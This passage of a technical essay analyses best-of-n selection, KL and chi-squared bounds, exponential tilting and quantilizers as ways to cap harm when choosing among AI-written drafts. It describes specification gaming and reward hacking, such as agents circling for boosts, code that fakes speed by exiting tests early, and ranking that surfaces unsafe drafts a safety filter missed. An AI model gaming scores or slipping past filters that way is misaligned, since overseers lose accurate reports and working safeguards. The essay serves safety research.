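| Drafts, $n$ | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Harm ceiling, $\delta$ = 1 in 1,000 | Harm ceiling, $\delta$ = 1 in a million | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 0.40% | 0.0004% | 1.03 |
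| 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 1.6% | 0.0016% | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49 | 9.5% | 0.01% | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4,999 | 99.995% | 1.0% | 3.85 |

The expected gain has no simple exact formula. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of computing it, gives $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ as the simplest upper limit. That limit is far too high for small $n$ (1.67 at four drafts, where the true figure is 1.03), but it shows how slowly the gain grows. Ten billion drafts raise the expected gain to only about 6.45 standard deviations.

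The harm ceiling, by contrast, grows in proportion to $n$ while harm stays rare. Going from 100 drafts to 10,000 adds 1.34 standard deviations to the score and can multiply the probability of a one-in-a-million harm by another factor of 100. With its original figures, the hospital can draw up to ten drafts and keep the probability of harm below 1 per cent, and ten drafts give a gain of 1.54 standard deviations. Gaining another half a standard deviation would take about thirty drafts and raise the ceiling to 3 per cent.

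### The usual KL formula is only an upper bound

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a model with finitely many possible outputs, $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. Papers on language models have quoted this formula as the exact value since at least 2020.

Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all $n$ draws produce it, which has probability $2^{-n}$. As $n$ grows, the probability of returning the better output approaches 1, and the KL divergence from the original model approaches $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The usual formula for this divergence grows without limit, and at ten draws it gives 1.40 nats when the true value is 0.685.

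The derivation above assumed that the drafts are all different. If an output is common enough to turn up several times among the drafts, the extra copies change nothing. The exact probability of returning $x$, when no two outputs tie, is the probability that no draft scores above $x$ minus the probability that every draft scores below it:

$$P(x)=F(x)^n-F_-(x)^n,$$

where $F_-(x)$ is the share of the reference distribution that scores strictly lower than $x$.

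Let $\varepsilon$ be the reference probability of the returned output. The usual formula is accurate when $n\varepsilon$ is far below 1 and can be badly wrong when $n\varepsilon$ is far above 1. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely output. If no single patch has a probability above one in a billion, the formula for 100 drafts is off by at most 0.00002 nats. The error can be large for short answers. The same researchers tested a version of Google's Gemma model on a few hand-picked prompts, including "What is the capital of France?". On the prompts with predictable answers, the formula was already too high at about 20 drafts.

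They propose to estimate the divergence from $\varepsilon$ instead:

$$d_n(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)^n\left(\ln n+(n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon)-\frac{n-1}{n}\right)+\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

When $n\varepsilon$ is small, the first term dominates and the estimate is close to the usual formula. When $n\varepsilon$ is large, the second term dominates and the estimate approaches $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the divergence of a model that always returns that one output. For the two-output example with ten draws, the estimate is 0.687 nats.

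The estimate from any single draw never exceeds the usual formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture. They do prove an upper bound that replaces $\varepsilon$ with the probability of the highest-scoring possible output, but a user who has seen only $n$ drafts rarely knows which output that is. The estimate can also vary widely between draws if a rare, high-scoring output appears in only some of them.

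The old formula overstates how far best-of-n is from the reference distribution, so using it at least errs on the side of caution. The harm ceiling doesn't depend on the formula.

Mroueh shows that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score. It remains an upper bound when outputs can tie, as they do in a pass-or-fail test. Suppose the hospital scores each draft 1 if it halves the response time and 0 if it doesn't, and picks at random among the drafts tied for the top score. With 10,000 drafts it almost always gets a success, but successful patches had a total probability of 1 in 10 before selection, so none of them can become more than ten times as likely. The cap is 10 instead of 10,000, and the KL divergence is at most $\ln 10$.

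### Drawing until one succeeds

With a pass-or-fail test, the hospital doesn't need to fix $n$ in advance. It can keep drawing until a draft passes, as it did earlier to get only excellent patches. This method, called *rejection sampling*, conditions exactly on passing, however many drafts it takes. The probability that the first success comes on draft $m$ and is patch $x$ is $(1-p)^{m-1}Q(x)$. Dividing by $(1-p)^{m-1}p$, the probability that the first success comes on draft $m$, gives $Q(x)/p$, which doesn't depend on $m$.

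With $p$ at 1 in 10, about one search in a hundred takes more than 43 drafts. A patch from such a search is no more likely to be harmful than one that passed on the first attempt, because rejection sampling applies the same standard however many drafts it takes. In best-of-n, a larger $n$ moves the whole distribution towards the top scores.

The number of drafts can nevertheless help to estimate $p$. If $M$ is the number drawn, Beirami and colleagues prove that

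$$\ln\frac1p=\mathbb{E}\left[1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac{1}{M-1}\right],$$

where the sum is zero if the first draft succeeds. A search that ends on the seventh draft contributes 2.45, and averaging over many searches gives an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence.

Rejection sampling at 1 in 10 and best-of-10 both take ten drafts on average, and both have a density ratio cap of 10. If excellent patches are the fastest tenth, rejection sampling always returns one, while best-of-10 does so 65 per cent of the time. The *win rate*, the probability that the chosen patch beats a fresh draft from the imitator, is 95 per cent for rejection sampling and 91 per cent for best-of-10.

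Beirami and colleagues nevertheless find that best-of-n does better than rejection sampling, because they compare the two at the same KL divergence. Best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.40 nats, against 2.30 for rejection sampling. To match it, rejection sampling would have to accept about the fastest quarter of patches, which would lower its win rate to 88 per cent but also lower its density ratio cap to about 4. So rejection sampling is better for limiting harm, even though best-of-n is better for limiting KL divergence.

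### The highest score for a given KL divergence

Best-of-n is not the best possible use of a KL budget. Among all distributions at a given KL divergence from $Q$, the one with the highest expected score is

$$P_\beta(x)=\frac{Q(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}}{Z},$$

where $r(x)$ is the score, $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference for high scores and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is called *exponential tilting*, and it is also the ideal solution of the KL-penalised reinforcement learning that developers use on language models.

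Mroueh proves that if the tails of the score are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy can raise the average score by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Tilting reaches this limit exactly when the score is normally distributed. At the KL divergences in the table, the limits are 1.13, 1.92, 2.69 and 4.05 standard deviations, and best-of-n achieves between 91 and 95 per cent of each.

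Tilting gains slightly more than best-of-n, but it can be much riskier. A tilted normal distribution has no cap on its density ratio, because $e^{\beta r}$ grows without limit as the score rises. Suppose the one-in-a-million patches that delete the records are also the fastest. Best-of-100 can produce one at most 0.01 per cent of the time. The tilted distribution with the same KL divergence produces one 1.9 per cent of the time, nearly 200 times as often. Its gain is 2.69 standard deviations, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. A developer who replaces best-of-n with reinforcement learning "at the same KL" may therefore lose most of the protection that best-of-n gave.

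*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows when best-of-n and tilting coincide. Best-of-n weights an output by $F^{n-1}$ and tilting weights it by $e^{\beta r}$, so they agree exactly only if $F$ is an exponential function of the score, up to some maximum score. Earlier work had shown that the two methods converge as the text gets longer if each token (a word or part of a word) is independent of the others, and the paper extends this to tokens that depend on a fixed number of preceding ones. However, $n$ has to grow exponentially with the length of the text, and only the divergence *per token* is known to vanish.

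The two methods are much closer when the aim is a high win rate rather than a high average score. Best-of-n beats a single fresh draft with probability $n/(n+1)$ when there are no ties, because the fresh draft has one chance in $n+1$ of being the best of all $n+1$ drafts. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, calculate the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence and find that best-of-n is always within one percentage point of it. They favour win rates because a score learned from people's choices between pairs of answers indicates only which answer is better, not by how much.

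The optimal policy for win rate tilts the imitator's distribution by rank. Since a rank can't exceed 1, there is a cap on how much this policy can multiply any output's probability, which is about 101 times at the KL divergence of best-of-100. The choice of objective therefore affects safety as well as quality. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that, among procedures that can only draw samples and score them, best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate but not for expected score.

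Selecting a patch part by part can also raise the cap while leaving the KL divergence almost the same. Suppose a patch consists of five functions whose scores are independent, vary equally and add up. The imitator writes four versions of each function, and the hospital keeps the fastest of each. This raises the patch's score by 2.30 standard deviations, about as much as keeping the best of 57 whole patches. The KL divergence is 3.18 nats when selecting by part and 3.06 when selecting whole patches. But each function can become up to four times as likely, so a particular combination of five can become up to $4^5$, or 1,024, times as likely, compared with 57 times for whole patches. Beirami and colleagues note that selection in blocks generally achieves a similar trade-off between score and KL with a tenth as many samples. That saves computing time, but it greatly raises the cap for a harm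 that depends on several parts together.

### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a compromise between best-of-n and tilting. The imitator writes $n$ drafts as before, but the hospital then picks draft $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r_i}$. With $\beta$ at zero this is plain imitation, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches best-of-n. If $\beta$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the result approaches exponential tilting, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

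A second setting helps when one is too coarse. In the paper's example, three outputs have probabilities of 75, 20 and 5 per cent and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Ordinary best-of-n falls clearly short of the highest score possible at its KL divergence until $n$ reaches about 50, but the soft version can come close to it at any $n$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) picks the number of drafts at random from a Poisson distribution and keeps the best draft, which gives nearly the same result as tilting.

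For safety, the advantage of the soft version is that its cap can stay low however many drafts the imitator writes. Suppose scores lie between 0 and $R$. A draft has the greatest advantage when it scores $R$ and all the others score 0, so the density ratio is at most

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\beta R}}.$$

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of this expression. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives an estimate that is much tighter in its experiments. The cap, which matters more for the hospital, never exceeds $e^{\beta R}$, so setting $\beta R$ to $\ln 10$ keeps harm within ten times $\delta$ even if someone draws a million drafts.

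This protection considerably limits the gain in quality. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that setting raises the average from 0.50 to at most 0.68, while best-of-10, with the same guaranteed cap, raises it to 0.91. Aminian and colleagues likewise conclude from their bounds that ordinary best-of-n is preferable when the score is correct.

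## Quantilizers: choosing in advance how much of the guarantee to spend

A hospital that conditions on a fixed standard finds out only afterwards how rare the successes were, and so by what factor harm may have grown. It could instead decide first how large a factor it can tolerate, and accept whatever gain in speed that allows. Jessica Taylor proposed a procedure for doing so, the *quantilizer*, in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). Someone chooses a fraction $q$, and then:

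1. A program ranks all the patches that the imitator might write, from the highest score to the lowest.
2. It keeps patches from the top of the ranking until their reference probabilities add up to $q$.
3. It draws one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

Patches above the threshold therefore have probability $P(x)=Q(x)/q$, and those below it have probability zero. A patch on the threshold gets the remaining probability. If several patches are on the threshold, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits the remainder among them in proportion to their reference probabilities.

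When $q=1$, the quantilizer simply imitates the engineer. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes an optimiser that always picks the highest-scoring patch the engineer could conceivably write. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer over human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The quantilizer conditions on a patch being in the top fraction $q$, so its density ratio cap is $1/q$ and its KL divergence is $\ln(1/q)$.

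### The two theorems

Taylor's theorems cover harms of different sizes. Let $c(x)$ be the hidden cost of patch $x$, meaning any damage that the score leaves out. Nobody has to know this function, but it must never be negative. Since no patch has become more than $1/q$ times as likely,

$$\sum_x P(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;\sum_x \frac{Q(x)}{q}\,c(x)=\frac1q\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x).$$

A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth thus has at most ten times the imitator's expected cost. This bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so it also covers damage that nobody at the hospital has thought of.

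The other theorem shows that no rule does better with so little information. Suppose the hospital knows only that the hidden cost averages at most $k$ under the reference distribution. Take any rule $P$, and let $x^*$ be the patch whose probability it has multiplied most, by a factor $t$. For all the hospital knows, the entire hidden cost falls on that one patch. Its cost would then be $k/Q(x^*)$, and the expected cost under $P$ would be

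$$P(x^*)\,\frac{k}{Q(x^*)}=tk.$$

The worst-case cost of any rule therefore depends only on its density ratio cap. Among rules with cap $t$, the quantilizer with $q=1/t$ has the highest average score. Any such rule can give a patch $x$ a probability of at most $tQ(x)$, and the quantilizer gives the highest-scoring patches that maximum and the rest zero.

Best-of-10 also has a cap of 10, but it sometimes picks patches below the top tenth. With normally distributed scores, it raises the average score by 1.54 standard deviations, while a quantilizer with the same cap raises it by 1.75. Exponential tilting has no cap when scores are normally distributed, so its worst-case harm is unlimited.

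The best rule changes if the hospital knows a limit on the average *squared* hidden cost. The hospital should then get the highest score it can for a given chi-squared divergence. The resulting rule, which has the form used in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), gives no weight to drafts below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far they score above it. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the cap is 10, this graded rule draws from the top fifth and averages 0.93. The quantilizer averages 0.95, but its chi-squared divergence is 9, compared with 5.7 for the graded rule.

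### Choosing q

To keep the probability of harm at or below a tolerated limit, the hospital needs $q$ to be at least $\delta$ divided by that limit. If $\delta$ is 1 in 1,000 and the limit is 1 per cent per patch, it can draw from the fastest tenth.

Suppose the hospital's trustees instead set a limit for the whole year, and accept a 20 per cent chance of at least one harmful patch in 100 fault reports, about twice the chance under plain imitation. If the patches don't affect one another, this limit allows a 0.22 per cent chance of harm per patch, so $q$ must be at least 0.45. The hospital can then discard only the slowest 55 per cent of patches. If scores are normally distributed, it gains 0.88 standard deviations, half of what it would gain at $q=0.1$.

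This calculation gives the smallest permissible $q$, which may not be the best one. Suppose the score estimates a patch's value in dollars and is spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, and the hidden cost averages $20 per patch under the reference distribution.

| $q$ | Average score | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 500 | 20 | 480 |
| 0.5 | 750 | 40 | 710 |
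| 0.2 | 900 | 100 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 950 | 200 | 750 |
| 0.01 | 995 | 2,000 | −1,005 |

The guaranteed value peaks at $q=0.2$. If the average hidden cost were $500 or more, it would peak at $q=1$, and the hospital should imitate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a formal model of an agent with a flawed reward. The agent can improve on present performance if it has to stay close enough to a mixture of existing policies. If it is sufficiently capable and only maximises the reward, it causes a catastrophe, unless the designers put an astronomical amount of information into specifying the reward.

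The hospital observes only the scores, which improve with every reduction in $q$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that whoever sets a quantilizer's acceptable risk can keep raising it and seem to improve performance, until a failure that may be sudden. It also questions how anyone would estimate the expected cost. The hospital should therefore set $q$ before looking at any scores, and lower it later only for a good reason.

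### Which hidden costs favour a quantilizer

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers the case where the hidden part of an output's value can also be positive. He defines the true value as the score plus this hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least $-k$ under the demonstrator. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention something important, but her own behaviour will usually respect it.

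If hidden harms can be arbitrarily large but hidden benefits can't exceed some amount $b$, the quantilizer still has the best guarantee. Its true value is at least

$$\text{average score}-\frac kq-\frac{(1-q)\,b}{q}.$$

The last term is needed because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the demonstrator's average, and the quantilizer may discard the patches with the benefits. If a patch in the dollar example can be worth up to $100 more than its score, the best $q$ rises from 0.2 to about 0.5 and the guarantee falls from $800 to $610.

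Under the reverse assumption, hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't. In the worst case, every patch that the quantilizer keeps has the maximum hidden harm, and the compensating benefits are all among the patches it dropped. The highest-scoring patch has the same worst-case hidden harm, so the hospital might as well choose it instead of quantilizing. With a maximum hidden harm of $300, full optimisation guarantees $700, the quantilizer at 0.2 guarantees $600 and imitation guarantees $480. With a maximum of $600, the guarantees are $400, $300 and $480, so imitation is best. Carey proves that, under this assumption, no intermediate quantilizer beats both full optimisation and imitation.

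When harms and benefits are both unbounded, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Suppose a few of the engineer's slow patches happen to prevent a disaster and a few of her fast ones cause one, and these effects cancel out in her average. A quantilizer that favours fast patches keeps the ones that cause disasters and drops the ones that prevent them. Taylor recognised this problem herself, and MIRI's announcement lists it as a limitation.

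In a forum post of the same year, *When to use quantilization*, Carey considers which case is realistic. A fully autonomous system could do unlimited good or harm, so he puts it in the case where only imitation is safe. Quantilizing might suit a narrower task if a modest improvement on the human is enough, the score and the demonstrations together cover everything that matters, and the system doesn't make enormous unseen benefits rarer. He leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

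The quantilizer theorem requires a *lower* limit on each action's hidden cost, so that benefits can't cancel out harms in the average. It doesn't require an upper limit. A single patch may do immense damage as long as the engineer writes it so rarely that the average stays finite. A commenter under *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a 2022 post by Adam Jermyn, objects that the guarantee disappears without an upper limit, which is a mistake if taken literally.

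But the commenter has identified a practical problem, because nobody can estimate the average cost without an upper limit on what a catastrophe can cost. Suppose the hospital examines 3,000 of the engineer's patches and finds no catastrophe. It can then be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 in 1,000 of her patches causes one. If a catastrophe costs at most $1 million, catastrophes add at most about $1,000 per patch to the average. If the cost of a catastrophe has no known limit, the clean record puts no limit on the average either. Jermyn replied that he doubted anyone could find a useful limit. The hospital can avoid the question by bounding only the *probability* of harm, but then its guarantee doesn't cover how bad a disaster could be.

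### Experiments on specification gaming

*Specification gaming* means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program trained to maximise its score circled in a small area, repeatedly hitting the same boost, and never finished the race. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, notes that circling scored only about 20 per cent more than a winning strategy. An agent that settles for a slightly lower score might therefore win the race instead.

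Everitt and colleagues prove a bound for an agent that chooses at random among the situations where its observed reward exceeds a threshold. If 200 situations have an observed reward of at least 0.8 and at most 10 of those readings are false, the agent's true reward averages at least $0.8\times190/200$, or 0.76. A maximiser might choose one of the 10 false readings and get no true reward.

Carey tested quantilizers with human demonstrations in three games. In each, he gave the programs a misleading score and judged them by a different measure.

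| Game | Human episodes | Score given to the programs | What the optimiser learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | To stay on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | To lean forward and fall over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | To trap the ball between two bumpers |

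The true measures were finishing quickly in Mountain Car, staying up and moving forward in Hopper, and points minus a penalty for trapping the ball in Video Pinball. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the human episodes by the misleading score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction. He trained each network five times and compared these networks with an imitator of all the episodes and an optimiser trained by reinforcement learning. His description of the method gives values of $q$ from 0.125 to 0.5, but his results include values as low as 0.01.

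In all three games, the optimiser got a high score but a poor true result, and the quantilizers did better. Only the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ in Hopper was clearly better than the imitator, and in the other two games the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator.

These results provide little evidence about the theorems. Video Pinball was the only game in which the hidden part of the value had an upper limit, as the guarantee requires, and quantilizers did best in a different game. The theorems also assume that the quantilizer samples exactly from the top of the reference distribution, whereas Carey's networks learned an approximation from limited data. The top hundredth of the data is about 38 episodes in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. A network may learn badly from so few episodes, which could explain why selection helped most in Hopper, the game with the most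 data.

### Repeated decisions and successors

According to MIRI, Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each patch, and no patch affects later fault reports, quantilizing each patch at $q=0.1$ still raises the expected total at most tenfold. But the caps multiply, as they do when the hospital selects a patch part by part, so if two patches delete the records only in combination, quantilizing each one separately can make that pair 100 times as likely. Ranking *pairs* of patches and drawing from the top tenth would limit the factor to 10, but the hospital would have to consider both fault reports together.

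A quantilizer might also build another machine that doesn't quantilize. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if the reference distribution makes that rare. *Embedded Agency* says that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. These claims are compatible. If the engineer would write a patch that installs an unrestricted optimiser one time in a million, a quantilizer at 0.1 does so at most one time in 100,000. But the cap doesn't apply to anything the optimiser does once it is running.

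### Is a quantilizer only an optimiser with a short output?

*Quantilization*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. It lists a 2021 post in which the user itaibn0 rejects the idea altogether, arguing that a quantilizer with $q=2^{-n}$ performs about as well as a perfect optimiser that can output only $n$ bits, give or take a constant number of bits.

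In itaibn0's argument, a strategy that takes $n$ bits to describe makes up roughly $2^{-n}$ of all random strategies, so a quantilizer with $q$ near $2^{-n}$ draws only strategies at least as good as that one. Conversely, a pseudo-random generator can list strategies in a fixed order, and a strategy from the top $2^{-n}$ will probably appear within the first few times $2^n$ entries. An optimiser can then specify that strategy's position in the list with about $n$ bits. MIRI had already considered restricting a machine's output and found that unsatisfactory, so itaibn0 concludes that quantilizers fail too.

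One reader answered that this depends on the reference distribution. Nearly all random commands to a coffee-making robot would only make it twitch, so a quantilizer over random commands needs a tiny $q$ to do anything useful. If people instead steer the robot by joystick and make coffee half the time, a quantilizer that draws from the top quarter of their attempts should almost always succeed. This corresponds to 2 bits of optimisation, used only to choose among things that people would do.

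This reply seems right. The equivalence restates $\ln(1/q)$ in bits, and $q=0.1$ is 3.3 bits. It shows that a small $q$ over random strategies offers little protection, but it doesn't show that a moderate $q$ over a careful engineer's patches is dangerous.

### Quantilizing a generative model

Jermyn considers the obvious way to build a quantilizer today: ask a generative model how a good person would do a task, draw many answers and keep one of the best. A single answer drawn without selection is about as safe as a good person's plan and no more powerful. Such a person is very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry or to take over the world, but both can become more likely as $q$ shrinks. He concludes that a quantilizer is more powerful than the underlying model only to the extent that it is more dangerous. He also worries that rare samples may imitate something other than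 a human.

This is correct as a claim about the guarantee, but actual harm rises by the full factor of $1/q$ only if the dangerous outputs are also among the highest-scoring.

Prompting also weakens the guarantee. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey notes that a prompted language model is like a quantilizer whose $q$ is the likelihood that a human would write that prompt, which is very low, so any guarantee is very weak.

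Jermyn also objects to the amount of computation required. A quantilizer gains only $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of optimisation but needs about $1/q$ samples for each output. If scores are normally distributed, ten drafts per output raise the average score by 1.75 standard deviations, and a million drafts raise it by 4.95. He suspects that a developer would do better to train a larger model for longer. One reply suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs, so that the developer has to do the extra sampling only once.

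Another reply proposes asking only for fairly good work and feeding it back into training, so that what counts as fairly good for the model gradually improves. Jermyn doubts that small steps make this safe, since a continuous path could lead from an average human to a dangerous model. Small steps can indeed compound, since ten rounds that each keep the better half can make an output up to 1,024 times as likely.

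Taylor had proposed "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only within a restricted domain, to get more benefit without a proportional rise in harm. Jermyn could not see how it avoids the trade-off, and none of the replies to his post explains it.

The most important reply to this comparison is that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that optimise without a generative model, not safer than the generative model underneath, and only in cases where the model's training data really is safe and the task needs little filtering. According to the same reply, the statistical trade-off is fairly unimportant next to the danger that the training data was unsafe to begin with.

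These priorities are right, but the two problems interact, because a smaller $q$ requires better evidence about the reference distribution. The 3,000 clean patches that support $\delta=0.001$ are enough for the hospital to draw from the top tenth and stay within its limit of 1 per cent. To draw from the top hundredth, it would need to show that $\delta$ is at most 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean patches. Those patches must also come from the imitator that the hospital runs, on the kinds of fault report it will receive.

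## When the score or the safety filter is wrong

The hospital scores each draft with a test program, which runs the draft on a sample of recorded traffic and measures how much faster the system responds. The hospital wants a system that is faster and still sound on next month's traffic, but nobody can measure that in advance. The test result is a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for true quality. Developers of language models mostly get their proxy scores from *reward models*, which are networks that predict which answers people would prefer. A safety filter is a proxy too, because it only estimates whether an output is unsafe.

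The ceilings on harm hold even if the score measures nothing. But while an accurate score gives the hospital some benefit in return for the risk, an inaccurate one may provide no benefit and may raise harm as far as the ceiling.

### Why the winner is overrated

A draft's score is its true quality plus an error. A draft can score highest because it is good or because its error is positive, and usually both contribute. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth.

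Suppose that quality and error are independent and have normal distributions of the same width. The top score among 100 drafts is then 3.55 standard deviations of quality above the average, and half of that is error. The chosen patch is therefore 1.77 standard deviations better than average, while selecting with an accurate score would have given one 2.51 better. Adding more drafts keeps improving the chosen patch, but by only half as much as its score rises.

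This changes if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are far more common than under a normal distribution. For instance, a patch that makes the test program exit at once may appear to be a million times faster. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ standard deviations of quality with probability $1/t^3$. Among a million drafts, the largest error is typically about 100 standard deviations, while the best draft is less than 5 better than average. The highest-scoring draft is therefore usually the one with the largest error, and since the error is unrelated to quality, that draft is on average hardly better than one picked at random.

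Limiting the KL divergence doesn't solve this, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). In the same example, errors above a million have a probability of $10^{-18}$. A model that produces drafts with such errors 1 time in 1,000, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence from the original of only 0.034 nats. Its average score is more than 1,000 standard deviations higher, but its average quality is exactly the same. If scores were normally distributed, no model at that divergence could raise the average score by more than 0.26 standard deviations.

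The cause is again the logarithm in KL. When the score's errors are heavy-tailed, they grow faster than that logarithm as outputs get rarer, so a model can always gain more score for the same KL by favoring rarer outputs with larger errors. The chi-squared divergence in this example is about a trillion, so even a loose limit on it would exclude the model. Clipping the score at a maximum also helps, because an absurdly high score then counts for no more than a very good one. In practice, reinforcement learning might never sample outputs this rare, but then limited sampling prevents the failure, rather than the KL penalty.

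### When more drafts make the result worse

In both examples, selection leaves the hospital no worse off, because the errors are independent of quality. It can leave the hospital worse off if the overrated drafts are also bad, as with patches that look fast because they skip a check.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurement of what happens when a model is optimized against an imperfect score, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They could not ask people to judge every output, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. This happened with both best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning. Their models are long out of date, but later researchers have reused the design.

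*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* asks when the fall has to happen. Let $u$ be a draft's rank by proxy score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let $r(u)$ be the average true quality of drafts at that rank. Best-of-$n$ picks rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$. After an integration by parts, the rate at which average quality changes with $n$ is

$$\int_0^1 r'(u)\,\ln\frac1u\;u^{n}\,du.$$

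This is a weighted sum of the slopes of $r$, and the weight is greatest near $u=1-1/n$. With 20 drafts, whether another one helps depends mostly on whether true quality is rising or falling around the 95th percentile. If $r$ slopes downward at the very top, adding drafts must eventually make the result worse.

For example, suppose true quality rises steadily from 0 at the bottom of the ranking to 0.9 at the 90th percentile, then falls to 0 at the top because the fastest patches get more and more of their speed from skipping checks. A single draft has an average quality of 0.45. Keeping the best-scoring of four raises the average to 0.62, but it falls to 0.53 with ten drafts and 0.09 with a hundred. Selecting from a hundred drafts is therefore much worse than taking a single one, even though the score agrees with true quality over nine tenths of the ranking.

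The paper calls the point after which true quality falls the *hacking threshold*, which is four drafts in this example. Its claim that the average changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, for any bounded measure of true quality, is too strong. Suppose true quality is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.6 and between 0.99 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-$n$ then averages 0.110 with one draft, 0.130 with two and 0.088 with seven, after which it rises again towards 1. The integral implies only that the average can't change direction more often than $r$ does, so if $r$ has a single peak, there is at most one threshold.

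The paper's remedy, HedgeTune, looks for that threshold directly. It requires both the proxy score and the true quality of a sample of outputs, and solves for the $n$ at which the integral is zero. For soft best-of-$n$, it adjusts how strongly the procedure favours high scores until score and true quality are no longer correlated among the selected outputs. Aminian and colleagues also find that softening the choice reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy is poor.

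In one experiment, the researchers had a small language model write 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top-scoring few per cent. When the proxy was wrong only for the top 5 per cent, tuned soft best-of-$n$ achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ with around 50 drafts or more. Another experiment used the design of Gao and colleagues, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak in gold reward whenever there was one. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, the best setting was not to select at all.

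HedgeTune is useful for getting the best average quality, but it does little about rare harm. If one patch in a million deletes all the records, a sample of 12,600 would probably contain none. The estimated threshold would then be the same whether such patches rank at the top or the bottom.

### How ranking undoes a safety filter

The natural precaution is to filter for safety first and rank only what passes. In the procedure Wachi and colleagues study, a model writes $n$ drafts, a filter rejects the ones that look unsafe, and the highest-scoring draft that remains is returned, or nothing if none does. The filter misses a few unsafe drafts, and if the ranking favours them, it can make unsafe outputs common again. The paper calls this *safety hacking*.

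Their analysis compares the two kinds of draft that pass. Let $A(t)$ be the probability that a single draft is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$, and let $B(t)$ be the same for unsafe drafts. If no safe draft scores above $t$ and at least one unsafe draft does, the winner is unsafe. If no unsafe draft scores above some level $s$ and at least one safe draft does, the winner is safe. The probability of an unsafe winner therefore lies between two limits:

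$$(1-A(t))^n-(1-A(t)-B(t))^n\;\le\;P(\text{unsafe})\;\le\;1-(1-B(s))^n+(1-A(s)-B(s))^n.$$

Both bounds hold for every choice of $t$ and $s$, so we can pick the values that bring them closest together. The bounds depend on how many safe and unsafe drafts to expect above a given score. If $n$ drafts contain on average at most 0.1 safe drafts and at least 3 unsafe drafts above $t$, the winner is unsafe at least 85 per cent of the time. If they contain on average at most 0.01 unsafe drafts and at least 5 safe drafts above $s$, the winner is unsafe at most 1.7 per cent of the time.

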